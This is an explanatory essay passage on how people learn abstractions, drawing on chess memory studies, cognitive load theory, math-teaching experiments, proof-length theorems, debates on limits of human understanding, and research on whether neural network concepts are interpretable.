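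Chemists also tend to find out sooner when they are wrong. They can often compare a calculated structure or spectrum with a measured one within days, unless the material has never been made. In psychology, an analysis published in 2012 found replications for only about 1% of articles. Gigerenzer points out that misreading the p-value made this worse, because someone who thinks p = 0.01 means that 99% of repeats would succeed has little reason to try one. Simple rules work better where feedback is fast. A factory inspector who stops the production line after a significant result can check the machine straight away, and doesn't need to believe that it is faulty.

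Somebody also has to maintain the method. In 2016 a large group of specialists compared 15 programs for density functional calculations on 71 crystals and found that the recent ones agreed very closely. That agreement rules out many programming errors, but not a bad choice of functional. By contrast, the best-selling statistics textbooks for psychologists were written mostly by non-statisticians. Users also have to adopt the improvements. The dispersion correction did not help chemists who kept copying their old settings, whereas a geneticist who ignores the stricter threshold will have trouble getting published.

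Meeting these three conditions would still not have ensured that people used p-values well, because many users want to know something that a p-value doesn't measure. A psychologist may want to know whether a theory is probably true, but a p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if the null hypothesis is true. Better software can only calculate that probability more precisely. A chemist who asks for an energy, by contrast, gets an approximate energy. Chemists might do no better than psychologists in a quiz about how their method works, and they can leave the derivation of a functional to specialists. But users of any method need to know what its answer means.

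## What makes an abstraction easier to learn?

People can use a method without understanding how it works, but to understand it they have to hold several new ideas in mind at once and see how they fit together. People can hold only a few ideas in mind at a time. Much of what psychologists know about how experts get around this limit comes from studies of chess.

### Memory for chess positions

The psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that chess masters consider about as many moves as weaker players do. But when he showed players a position for five seconds or less, masters could put nearly all of its 25 or so pieces back in the right places, while weaker players could not.

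*Perception in Chess* (Chase and Simon, 1973) repeated the test with a master, a good club player and a beginner. Each looked at a position for five seconds and then rebuilt it from memory. With positions from the middle of real games, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the club player eight and the beginner four. With randomly shuffled pieces, all three players did worse than the beginner had on real positions, and the master had no advantage.

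Chase and Simon concluded that the master's short-term memory held about as many items as anyone else's, but that one of his items could be a whole group of pieces, which they called a chunk. To find the chunks, they filmed the players and timed each placement. Pieces that a player put down within two seconds of each other tended to be related, for example by forming a row of pawns or by one defending the other. After a longer pause, the next piece was related to the last one little more than chance would predict. The master's first chunk in a middle-game position averaged 3.8 pieces and the beginner's 2.4.

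The master recalled 7.7 chunks per middle-game position and the beginner 5.3. This does not fit the idea that everyone's memory holds the same number of items, which predicts that the master would recall larger chunks but no more of them. There was one player at each level, so any of these numbers could reflect the individual rather than the skill.

Later studies confirmed that stronger chess players have a large memory advantage on real positions, but found that they also have a small one on random boards. In *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, Gobet and Simon (1996) found that the strongest players recalled random boards better than the weakest in 12 of 13 experiments. The exception was Simon's own experiment with Chase. Players recalled roughly one extra piece on random boards for every 400 rating points, compared with about five on real positions.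 Gobet and Simon argue that shuffling creates a few familiar patterns by accident, and that masters recognise more of them because they know more patterns. Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, found the same in music, programming and other fields. Experts did better in 49 of 55 experiments, although the average correlation between expertise and recall fell from 0.41 to 0.29 once Sala and Gobet allowed for unpublished results.

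Gong, Ericsson and Moxley (2015), in *Recall of Briefly Presented Chess Positions and Its Relation to Chess Skill*, tested 25 rated players and 25 people who could not correctly say how a knight or a pawn moves. They identified chunks as pieces that a person recalled together on two separate attempts, rather than by timing the recall. Among the rated players, the better players' largest chunks were bigger. None of the players was a master, so the study provides little evidence about the strongest players.

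People seem to save effort on abstractions in much the same way that chess players do with chunks, although a chunk is only a familiar pattern. A student who reads the epsilon-delta definition of a limit has to keep track of f, c, L, ε, δ and x, and of which may depend on which. An analyst has used the definition so often that they can treat "has a limit" as a single item and think about a sum of infinitely many functions that each have one. Such experts don't need an unusual memory. According to Gobet and Simon, the few studies that tested chess players on tasks unrelated to chess found no general advantage.

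### Fifteen symbols or one

Cognitive load theory, which John Sweller and other educational psychologists have developed since the 1980s, turns this into an account of why a lesson is hard. Chen, Paas and Sweller (2023), in *A Cognitive Load Theory Approach to Defining and Measuring Task Complexity*, count the elements that a learner has to consider together. Learning the symbols of all the chemical elements is a lot of work, but you can learn that Na means sodium without thinking about chlorine. Solving 3x = 9 is different. A beginner sees

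3x = 9, 3x/3 = 9/3, x = 3,

which is 4 + 8 + 3 = 15 symbols, and none of the steps makes sense without the others. Someone who knows algebra sees one familiar move.

Chen and colleagues distinguish two sources of load: *intrinsic* load, which comes from the content itself, given what the learner already knows, and *extraneous* load, which comes from the presentation. Beginners usually learn more from studying a worked solution than from solving a problem by trial and error, because wrong turns use up much of their memory. For people who already know the subject, this advantage disappears and can even reverse, because they have to read through steps they don't need. Researchers call this the expertise reversal effect, and the Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* warns teachers about it. This means no single textbook can be the clearest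 for everybody.

A lower load does not always mean better understanding. Chen and colleagues describe a study in which students found equations easier when they learned to move a term to the other side and flip its sign than when they learned to perform the same operation on both sides. The first method involves fewer elements, but the second shows why the answer is right.

The theory is also hard to test because the number of elements depends on what a person has already grouped together, which researchers can only estimate from a test or a teacher's judgment. If they estimate it from how hard the person finds the task, the explanation is circular. People's ratings of how complex a task feels are unreliable too. The Crowther Centre's *Can prior knowledge increase task complexity?* describes cases, such as ecosystems, in which experts report more intrinsic load than novices because the novices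 have not noticed how complicated the problem is. Significance testing may be another such case, since the three-step ritual feels simple to people who have never heard of statistical power.

### Flags, cups and ladybirds

Teachers usually introduce an abstraction through familiar examples. In 2008 Jennifer Kaminski, Vladimir Sloutsky and Andrew Heckler reported in *Science* that this can backfire. Their university announced the finding under the headline *Concrete Examples Don't Help Students Learn Math, Study Finds* (2008), and a *New York Times* column advised teachers to focus on abstract equations.

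In one experiment, American undergraduates learned a mathematical group with three members. It works like adding 0, 1 and 2 and keeping the remainder after dividing by 3, so 1 + 1 = 2, 1 + 2 = 0 and 2 + 2 = 1. Eighteen students learned the rules with a flag, a square and a circle, which an archaeologist had supposedly found. Twenty learned them by combining measuring cups that were one third, two thirds or completely full and saying how much was left over. For example, two thirds and two thirds make one full cup with one third left over.

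All the students then tried a "children's game from another country", played with a ladybird, a vase and a book. The experimenters told them that the rules were like the ones they had just learned and gave four examples. Both groups had learned their own version about equally well, but on the new game the students who had learned with symbols scored 76% and those who had used cups scored 44%.

De Bock, Deprez and colleagues (2011), in *Abstract or Concrete Examples in Learning Mathematics?*, thought the test favoured students who had learned with symbols. They reasoned that the test game was itself abstract, since a ladybird, a vase and a book have no more to do with remainders than a flag does. They divided 105 Belgian students into four groups, which learned with either symbols or cups and then took either the ladybird test or a new one about thirds of a pizza. Kaminski's result held on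 the ladybird test, but on the pizza test the students who had learned with cups did better.

Trninic, Kapur and Sinha examined the cup example itself in *The Disappearing "Advantages of Abstract Examples in Learning Math"*. The full cup acts as zero in this group, so a student has to accept that a full cup plus a full cup is a full cup, and the familiar sum 1/3 + 2/3 = 3/3 suggests three when the answer should be zero. They used an empty cup as zero instead. They also presented every version as a children's game, because the original cover stories for the everyday objects were odd (in one, a pizzeria's cook burned part of every order). They then tested 76 students in Switzerland.

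| Average score (%) | On the version taught | Ladybird, vase and book | Pizza or tennis balls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaminski, symbols | 80 | 76 | – |
| Kaminski, cups | 76 | 44 | – |
| De Bock, symbols | 71 and 64 (two groups) | 75 | 73 |
| De Bock, cups | 77 and 76 (two groups) | 50 | 84 |
| Trninic, symbols | 70 | 78 | 90 |
| Trninic, cups with an empty one | 95 | 73 | 95 |

With the better cups, the large gap on the ladybird test shrank to five points, which could easily be chance. The students who learned with cups also did slightly better on a test with bare numbers and remainders after division by 5 (78% against 70%), though this difference wasn't statistically significant either. The Swiss students probably weren't just more able, because those who learned with symbols scored about the same on the ladybird test in all three countries. But Trninic and colleagues changed the cups and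 the stories at the same time, so nobody knows how much each change contributed.

The disagreement is therefore more about whether an example behaves like the idea it illustrates than about whether the example is concrete or abstract. What people know about cups didn't fit the rules of this group, even though that familiarity made the full cup look helpful. Yorgey's burrito analogy misleads people about monads in a similar way.

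Many teachers would rather use both kinds of example, starting with objects and gradually replacing them with symbols. Psychologists call this concreteness fading. Nicole McNeil and Emily Fyfe tried it in 2012 with Kaminski's materials, and the students who moved from pictures to symbols did best on transfer. But in one of Kaminski's comparisons, as The Psychologist reported, students who had only the abstract version did better than those given a mix. *Teaching with concrete and abstract visual representations* (2011), however, found that students did better with both kinds of diagram, and attributed this to the combined support of the two. The results probably differ because learners gain from having both only when they can see which part of the picture each symbol replaces.

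All this fits the advice to F# programmers to work with lists before learning about monads. But most students in the Swiss experiment finished within an hour, and a three-member group has only nine sums to learn, so these experiments can't show how many examples a person needs before learning about schemes.

### How understanding passes between mathematicians

Psychologists usually study one learner with one set of materials, but the topologist and Fields medalist William Thurston described learning among researchers in his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*. He thought mathematicians succeed when they help people understand mathematics, and that producing theorems is only part of this.

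In Thurston's account, two people who work in the same subfield can get an idea across in minutes, with gestures, sketches and half-sentences. A lecture is more formal, and a paper is more formal still. The writer turns a way of thinking into symbols and logic, and the reader has to turn them back into a way of thinking. A lot gets lost in the process. For example, Thurston listed several ways to think of the derivative, including a ratio of infinitely small changes, a rule for manipulating symbols, the slope of a tangent, a speed and the best straight-line approximation. A reader can't tell from a formal definition which of these the writer had in mind.

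Chunking may explain why experts write this way. They have used the parts of an idea together for so long that they no longer notice the separate parts, so they leave out steps a newcomer needs.

Thurston's main evidence was his own career. In the 1970s he proved a series of strong theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers like the pages of a book. His success seemed to drive people away from the subject, and mathematicians advised one another not to enter it because he was using up its open problems. He partly blamed his papers, which assumed a background that few readers had. When he turned to three-dimensional spaces, he put more effort into lecture notes and into explaining how he thought, much as Dyson did for Feynman diagrams, and many people took up the subject. But he had also left fewer obvious problems for others in foliations, so better papers alone might not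 have kept people there.

### Research debt

Chris Olah and Shan Carter's *Research Debt* (2017) argues more broadly that much of the difficulty of learning a research subject is a debt rather than a sign of progress. The debt grows when researchers publish ideas with poor explanations, before anyone has fully digested them, or with bad notation and abstractions. Olah and Carter call the work of reducing it distillation. They think distillation can take as much effort and insight as the original discovery, because a good explanation often changes the idea. When the changed version ends up in textbooks and standard tools, it has gone through what Terence Tao calls canonicalization.

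Their argument rests on a trade-off between the author's time and the readers' time. If an author spends *a* hours on an explanation and each of N readers spends *b* hours understanding it, the total is a + bN hours. With many readers, even a small cut in *b* saves a lot of time. Olah says that over 100,000 people read his average blog post, so saving each of them a second saves about 30 hours in total.

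Suppose a paper takes 20 hours to write and 10 hours to read. Another 100 hours of work would cut the reading time to 6 hours, so the rewrite breaks even after 100 / 4 = 25 readers. With 1,000 readers, it saves 3,900 hours overall. But the author does all the extra work, while the readers get the benefit. Olah and Carter think this imbalance matters more than any wish to look clever. In their experience, most good researchers can't justify taking the time away from new results, and those who would like to specialise in explanation have no career path.

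Their complaint doesn't apply to every paper. By the same calculation, the rewrite wastes 60 hours if only ten people will ever read the paper, so some research debt can be left alone.

Olah and Carter also suggest why researchers specialise. When everyone in a group wants to follow everyone else's work, each person has more to read as the group grows, and eventually people narrow their interests to cope. Jones's data on later starts and narrower careers fit this explanation as well as they fit his own, which is that there is more to know. The best remedy depends on which explanation is right, since better explanations of existing research would shorten training a lot if Olah and Carter are right but only somewhat if Jones is.

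### What better explanation can and cannot remove

To see what explanation contributes, you need to compare learners who have the same background and study the same content. The Swiss students come close to this. They learned the same nine sums, and those with the better cups scored 95% on them, while those with symbols scored 70%. In the Miami calculus trial, active classes raised the pass rate without removing any mathematics. These large effects support Olah and Carter's view that people too readily mistake ordinary explanations for the best possible ones.

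Even when the explanation is roughly the same, some readers learn faster than others. Tomonaga's students learned Feynman's diagrams from papers faster than the Soviet physicist did, partly because they already knew a similar method. A reader without that background would have needed more than a clearer version of Dyson's papers.

Some prerequisites turn out to be unnecessary. Thompson's engineers could differentiate without using limits, and the British teenagers could work out teleportation without using matrices. In both cases somebody had found a method that didn't need the prerequisite, though the teenagers' method also left out part of the subject.

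This makes Olah and Carter's claim difficult to test in its broadest form. They count bad abstractions as debt, so finding a better one shows that the old difficulty was debt, but failing to find one doesn't show that it wasn't. The claim is easier to judge for a particular subject, by asking who has tried to explain it and for how long. A three-year-old result explained only in its discoverers' papers is probably harder than it needs to be. That is less likely for class field theory, which mathematicians have been rewriting for generations. Its students probably still have to work with the definitions until they can think of several of them as one.

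## Must every powerful concept have a form that people can grasp?

Class field theory may still have an easy explanation that nobody has found. A theoretical argument might show either that every powerful concept must have an easy form or that some can't have one. Logicians have proved several theorems that seem relevant, and philosophers have long disagreed about whether human understanding has limits.

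### Boolos's curious inference

The philosopher George Boolos published a striking example in 1987, which Ketland (2025), in *Boolos's Curious Inference in Isabelle/HOL*, sets out in full. It uses a function f of two positive whole numbers, with three rules:

- f(n, 1) = 2
- f(1, x + 1) = f(1, x) + 2
- f(n + 1, x + 1) = f(n, f(n + 1, x))

The values soon become enormous:

| | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 3 | x = 4 |
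|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(1, x) | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| f(2, x) | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| f(3, x) | 2 | 4 | 16 | 65,536 |
| f(4, x) | 2 | 4 | 65,536 | a tower of 65,536 twos |

A tower of twos is 2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, and so on. A tower of only five twos has almost 20,000 digits.

Suppose that the number 1 has some property D, and that whenever a number has D, so does the next. Then f(5, 5) obviously has D, but the length of the proof depends on which concepts it can use. First-order logic lets you talk about all numbers but not about all sets of numbers. Roughly speaking, a first-order proof has to go from 1 to f(5, 5) one number at a time. Boolos showed that any such proof has at least f(4, 4) symbols, too many for anyone to write down. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026) gives a larger figure, about f(5, 5) steps, for systems without lemmas (intermediate results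 that you prove once and then reuse), and adds that first-order lemmas would not make the proof feasible.

Second-order logic also lets you talk about all sets, and the proof then takes about a page. Call a set *inductive* if it contains 1 and the next number after each of its members. Let N be the collection of things that belong to every inductive set. N is inductive, so it contains 5. The things with property D form an inductive set, so everything in N has D. It remains to show that f(5, 5) is in N.

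The first row of the table starts with 2, which is in N, and each later entry is the one before it plus 2, so the whole row is in N. If all of row n is in N, then all of row n + 1 is too, because it also starts with 2, and by the third rule each later entry is an entry of row n, at a position that is already in N. The rows that are entirely in N therefore form an inductive set, which must include row 5, so f(5, 5) is in N.

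This argument uses the concept of an inductive set, which a first-year mathematics student can learn, and it doesn't require knowing how big f(5, 5) is. Adding a few axioms about sets would make the first-order proof short as well, so that proof is long only because the original premises don't provide the concept.

Finding the concept was harder for computers than using it. In *Automation of Boolos' Curious Inference in Isabelle/HOL* (Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues, 2025), a computer found the proof automatically, but only after people had supplied one or two definitions.

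### How much do concepts and lemmas save?

Kurt Gödel had announced a general result of this kind in 1936. A stronger system of arithmetic proves new theorems, but it also has far shorter proofs of some old ones. For any function f that a computer could calculate, however fast it grows, some theorems have a proof of length n in the stronger system but none as short as f(n) in the weaker one. The logician Samuel Buss published the first publicly known proof of Gödel's result in 1994, according to his abstract on PhilArchive.

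A sentence that refers to itself shows how this can happen. Peano arithmetic is the usual set of axioms for whole numbers, and a googolplex is 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros. Consider the sentence "Peano arithmetic has no proof of this sentence with fewer than a googolplex symbols". If it had such a proof, the axioms would have proved something false. So if the axioms are consistent, the sentence is true. Peano arithmetic can also prove it, by checking every string of fewer than a googolplex symbols. A system that also assumes Peano arithmetic is consistent can instead use the short argument in this paragraph.

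Some stronger systems shorten proofs by less. *Lévy-Montague reflection is Π¹₁-conservative over WKL₀* (2026) mentions one pair of theories in which the reduction is at most polynomial, such as from n³ lines to n, and another in which it is hyperexponential.

Lemmas can shorten proofs as much without any new axioms. In the 1930s Gerhard Gentzen proved that any proof in pure logic can be rewritten without lemmas by repeating each lemma's argument wherever it is used. Suppose a proof uses one lemma twice, that lemma uses another twice, and so on through 30 lemmas. Without lemmas, the last argument appears 2³⁰ times, or about a billion. Around 1980, Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov found theorems for which the growth is far worse, like a tower of exponentials. *The Epsilon Calculus and Herbrand Complexity* explains that every proof of these theorems without lemmas is that long, so a cleverer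 way of removing the lemmas would not help.

Such extreme cases are rare in ordinary mathematics. In *Studying proof data with proof theory*, Aryal (2026) measured about 143,000 proofs in mathlib, the main human-written library of mathematics for the proof assistant Lean. Some would be 2³⁰⁰ to 2⁴⁵⁰ times longer without their intermediate claims. But 74% of the intermediate claims were used only once, so they organised a proof without shortening it. Storing each repeated piece once could halve the length of only about 2% of the proofs. However, Aryal counted only exact repeats within single proofs, and a lemma is often more useful than this count shows because it covers many different cases.

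Definitions and theorems that build on one another across the whole library save much more. *Compression is all you need* (Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues, 2026) expanded each entry in mathlib into Lean's basic terms. The longest came to about 10¹⁰⁴ terms. Each extra layer of definitions roughly doubled the expanded length, but the typical entry as written stayed at about 50 to 120 words and symbols through some 300 layers. Mathematicians can therefore build enormous structures from pieces that are each short enough to read.

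Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, argue that machines need this kind of compression too. A machine a billion times faster than a person would still need as long for 10¹⁰⁴ steps as the person would for 10⁹⁵. This is a good reason to expect powerful AI systems to use abstractions, but not to expect those abstractions to suit people. Barkeshli and colleagues expect different reasoners to find different abstractions useful. They suggest that a superhuman AI mathematician might be satisfied with a two-page explanation of Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Mathlib can't show how much useful mathematics lacks short layers, because it contains only what people have managed to write.

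### Strings with no short description

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million alternating 0s and 1s have low complexity, because a very short program prints them. Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 bits, but fewer than 2⁹⁹⁰ programs shorter than 990 bits. So fewer than one in 1,024 of these strings can be compressed by more than ten bits, whichever programming language you use.

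Abbreviations shorten some kinds of string much more than others. With signs for 1, 10, 100 and so on, you can replace 999,999 tally marks with 54 signs, nine of each kind. But Aksenov and colleagues prove that if the order of the symbols matters, even a fairly large stock of abbreviations shortens nearly all long strings by no more than a constant factor, because there are too few short expressions to represent them all. They argue that the mathematics people value behaves more like the tally marks.

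Some truths also have no short proof in a given system, like the sentence about a googolplex. A less contrived candidate is the statement that the logical conditions in a long, patternless list cannot all hold at once. Computer scientists widely believe, but have not proved, that in any given system some statements of this kind have only very long proofs.

We can learn little from these theorems about the concepts that scientists need. A patternless string has no powerful concept behind it, so a scientist who can't simplify it hasn't missed one. A pattern that is real but large is more worrying. For example, a record of a billion measurements, each a 0 or a 1, might repeat the same patternless table of a million entries a thousand times. Anyone with the table could predict the whole record and store it in about a thousandth of the space. But the table can't be shortened much, and it is too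 long for anyone to keep in mind. People could still notice the repetition and look up the entries, which would be a form of black-box use.

This invented example shows that a powerful regularity can lack a short description, but it can't show how often such regularities occur in nature. The theorems also concern only the number of symbols in a description, and a short statement can still be hard to understand, like the epsilon-delta definition of a limit.

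### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, calls people "universal explainers". DYEL's *Universal explainers* takes this to mean that any human mind could, with enough time and the right knowledge, understand whatever any other human mind can. This version does not cover concepts that no human has. Naval's *Explanations That Reach the Entire Universe* (2021) makes the stronger claim that we can understand anything that can be understood.

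The best argument for the bolder version starts from the universality of computation, which Deutsch discusses in Naval's *Deutsch Files II*. A computer needs only a few simple operations to be universal, which means that with enough memory and time it can imitate any other computer. Deutsch thinks it can also imitate any physical object. If thinking is a physical process, such a computer could imitate even a far more intelligent alien. A person with a pencil and unlimited paper can carry out any program one step at a time, so the alien's only advantages would be speed and memory, and people can increase their own with notebooks and machines.

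But carrying out a program isn't the same as understanding it. Someone who worked through the alien's program by hand for a billion years would write down the alien's conclusions but might not know what any of them meant. The philosopher John Searle made a similar objection in 1980 to the idea that running the right program is enough for understanding. Deutsch therefore needs a further premise, that a human mind can understand any explanation and not merely work through it on paper. This may be true, but the universality of computation doesn't prove it. We can at least conceive of a creature that can learn many explanations but not all of them.

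### Chomsky and McGinn on limits of kind

The linguist Noam Chomsky (2014), in *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, thinks biology should lead us to expect such limits. The genes that let people grow arms and legs also prevent them from growing wings. Similarly, the mental structure that lets people develop quantum theory may put other theories out of reach. No amount of training will teach a rat to run a maze in which it has to turn right at every prime number, because it has no concept of a prime. "Are we some kind of angels?" he asks in *Noam Chomsky and Andrea Moro on the Limits of Our Comprehension*. He also replies to Deutsch that an infinite series of explanations can still leave things out, just as the infinitely many whole numbers don't include the square root of 2.

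That reply also supports the opposite view, because people who started with whole numbers went on to define the square root of 2. Rats can't write, read one another's notes or define new concepts. Humans may still have limits, but the comparison with rats doesn't show where they are. *Chomsky & Penrose on the Explicable and Inexplicable* objects that Chomsky doesn't say what in particular the mind can't grasp. In his conversation with the linguist Andrea Moro, Chomsky does suggest voluntary action, the creative use of language and the experience of seeing red, but says only that they may be permanent mysteries.

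Chomsky's best historical example is gravity. Galileo and his successors thought they understood something only if they could picture it as a machine whose parts push on one another. Newton's gravity acts across empty space, which Newton considered absurd. Chomsky argues that scientists never made gravity intelligible in Galileo's sense, and settled for theories they could understand even if they couldn't understand the world itself. Even if he is right, physics students can learn Newton's law and apply it correctly to new cases, so people can use a concept that doesn't meet Galileo's standard.

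In *Can We Solve the Mind—Body Problem?*, the philosopher Colin McGinn (1989) argues that some natural property of the brain explains consciousness, but that humans are "cognitively closed" to it, meaning that their ways of forming concepts can't reach it. People can find their experiences by looking inward, but not how these depend on the brain. When they examine the brain, they find only things arranged in space, and no arrangement in space seems to explain an experience. They could try to infer the missing property, but McGinn thinks that anything they inferred from physical observations would explain only more physical observations. He thinks greater intelligence wouldn't help as long as people formed their concepts in the same ways.

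The weak point in McGinn's argument is his restriction on inference. He accepts that mathematical concepts don't seem to depend on perception or introspection, so people evidently have at least one other way of forming concepts. He also acknowledges that John Locke used similar reasoning to conclude that the true science of matter was beyond us, and that Locke now looks wrong. Arias Domínguez (2019), in *La clausura cognitiva permanece abierta*, considers the thesis an intuition rather than an argument, and a poor fit with intellectual history. Demircioğlu, in *Against McGinn's Mysterianism*, argues that McGinn's claim that a natural explanation exists conflicts with his reasons for thinking people can't find it.

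Even if McGinn is right about consciousness, most of science is unaffected. His argument is about a gap between experience and the brain, and gives no reason to think that people are unable to grasp a concept in algebra or chemistry. Chomsky's argument applies more widely, but it doesn't identify any particular concept that is out of reach.

### What can someone learn in a career?

Deutsch disagrees with Chomsky and McGinn about whether unlimited time and notebooks would be enough, but working scientists have neither. Someone who works 2,000 hours a year for 40 years has 80,000 hours, enough to read 288 million symbols at one per second. Nobody could read a billion-symbol proof in a career at that rate, even if a patient student could follow each step. Boolos's first-order proof is too long even for a machine to write out.

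Several people can divide a billion-symbol proof among themselves, as mathematicians divided the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, but then none of them needs to understand all of it.

In the break-even calculation for a single learner, the obstacle is the time it takes to learn the concept. A concept that takes 100,000 hours to learn is within human understanding in Deutsch's sense, but no number of problems would make it worth learning, because the learner's career would end first. Somebody might find a formalism that cuts the 100,000 hours to 1,000, as has happened in less extreme cases, but even if Deutsch is right about universality, that doesn't guarantee such a formalism exists.

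## Do more capable AI systems use concepts that people find clearer?

An AI system doesn't have to finish learning within a forty-year career, so it could use concepts that no person has time to learn. It could also use much the same concepts as people. A neural network's concepts form during training without anyone choosing them, so researchers have to look inside the finished network to find out which ones it uses.

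### What a concept in a network is

A neural network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron adds up numbers from the layer before, giving some more weight than others, and passes on its own number, called its activation. A concept inside a network is a pattern of activations that appears for inputs that have something in common and that later layers use. The pattern may be one active neuron, such as one that responds to dogs' heads, or a particular mixture of many neurons, which researchers call a direction. According to *How are linear representations learned?* (2026), high-level concepts often behave approximately like directions. To find a concept, researchers collect the pictures or sentences that activate a neuron or direction most strongly and look for what they share. They then switch off or strengthen that neuron or direction and check whether the network's output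 changes as expected.

Researchers can easily find concepts that aren't there. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and got signs of brain activity, because the usual analysis ran many tests without correcting for their number. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn that several standard methods also give plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Directions can also mislead, as Hewitt (2026) showed in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. He found a single direction that steered a language model towards four different tasks, depending on how much of it he added.

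### Olah's graph

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who posts as evhub, explained Chris Olah's graph of interpretability against model strength in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (2019). The curve starts high, dips, rises to a peak and falls again:

1. Very simple models are clear. Linear regression might predict a house's price by multiplying its floor area by one fixed number and its age by another, and anyone can read those numbers.
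2. Middling models are confused. They don't have the capacity to represent the concepts they need, so they rely on muddled substitutes.
3. Models near human level have crisp concepts that people recognise. Olah had found the image classifier InceptionV1 easier to interpret than AlexNet, an older and weaker one.
4. Stronger models still have crisp concepts, but these are increasingly alien.

When a reader asked where the Go program AlphaGo Zero belonged on the graph, Olah replied that he could only speculate. He hoped people could still understand its abstractions with effort. He expected abstractions further along the curve to be "extremely useful if you can internalize them" but increasingly hard to grasp. In the break-even sum, these take little effort to use but more and more effort to learn. Schemes are also hard to learn and useful once learned, but their first students could ask Grothendieck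 to explain them.

Hubinger thought the curve might fall at the end only because the graph was drawn for people interpreting models without help. If AI systems helped interpret other AI systems, the curve might level off or keep rising. This would help people check what a model is doing, but if only the AI assistants understood its concepts, people would again be using the model without understanding how it works.

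Olah later warned people not to take the graph too seriously. He had drawn it for a talk in about 2017 to illustrate a vague intuition that might not be true. He did think some models had become harder to understand and then easier, but said his observations were not systematic. The graph also has no units on either axis, so comparing two models can hardly disprove it. Two equally clear models could be on opposite sides of the dip, so a proper test needs a series of models.

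### Nine vision models

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) compared nine image classifiers in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. The smallest and oldest, GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), had 6.8 million parameters (adjustable numbers), and the largest had 89 million.

For each neuron-like unit, participants saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images activated it more. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units. When the example images were real photographs, people chose correctly about 80% of the time for every model, and none of the models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. The two newest designs did slightly worse. Training on 400 million images instead of one million made no practical difference.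 Models that classified images more accurately or made more human-like decisions were not clearer either.

This is evidence against the rise in Olah's graph, at least over that range of sizes. But all nine models are tiny by today's standards, and the study tested units one at a time. If a larger model represented a crisp concept across twenty units, participants would have seen twenty confusing units.

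### Three concepts in two neurons

Researchers had reason to suspect that networks spread concepts across neurons. Anthropic (2023) cited a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so concepts share neurons.

Suppose a network has two neurons and needs three concepts. It can give each concept its own direction, 120° apart:

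| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 |
| Car | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Cloud | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A later layer checks for a concept by multiplying each activation by the matching number in that concept's row and adding the results. A picture of a cat produces the activations 1 and 0, so "cat" scores 1 and the other two concepts score −0.5. If the later layer ignores negative scores, it correctly detects only the cat. A picture with a cat and a car produces 0.5 and 0.87, so both concepts score only about 0.5. If all three are in the picture, the activations cancel to zero and the network detects none of them. The scheme therefore works well only if the concepts rarely occur together. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes a larger toy network that had to represent 400 features with 30 neurons.

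All three concepts in this example are familiar, but neither neuron has a clear meaning. Neuron 2 goes up for cars and down for clouds. Many researchers therefore stopped studying neurons and trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, on the activations. It redescribes them with a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. In this example, it would turn the two numbers back into cat, car and cloud. Superposition also gave a reason to expect a rise in Olah's graph, because a larger network has more neurons to divide among its concepts.

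A neuron can also seem to represent a mixture of unrelated things because the observer lacks the concept that connects them. A comment on *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of a neuron that tracks entropy, a measure of disorder in physics. Someone who knew only about temperature would see the neuron become more active both when things are warmer and when two gases mix, and would conclude that it tracked two unrelated things.

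### Were the neurons clear all along?

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October 2026 by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that superposition is the wrong explanation for InceptionV1. Cammarata had helped to find the best-known example of superposition. In 2019 he and Olah saw a car feature apparently spread across a set of dog neurons, and assumed that later neurons put it back together. He now says that no later neuron does this, and that he never saw a second example.

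Cammarata blames the network's design instead. He made ordinary improvements to InceptionV1's architecture and retrained it at the same size on the same data. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99 to 100% in the retrained network. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly interpretable. A small version has one neuron for many kinds of car, while a large one has separate neurons for specific cars.

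If Cammarata is right, this series does not show Olah's dip, because the smaller networks have coarser concepts rather than confused ones. But his result is hard to reconcile with Zimmermann and colleagues' finding that newer designs were no clearer. The results may differ because Cammarata has studied such neurons for years and used better tools, while Zimmermann's participants were online workers who had 18 pictures to judge from. Having similar participants judge Cammarata's networks would be a good test of this.

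Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand the remaining 2 to 4%. He reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters. A project he had started at OpenAI in 2023 put the interpretable share in an older model at about 1.7%, but the tools and the standard have changed since then, so the jump doesn't show that newer models are clearer. Cammarata also counts offshoots as part of one job. One neuron he followed first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself". A stricter judge might call that two jobs, and Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on what counts as one thing.

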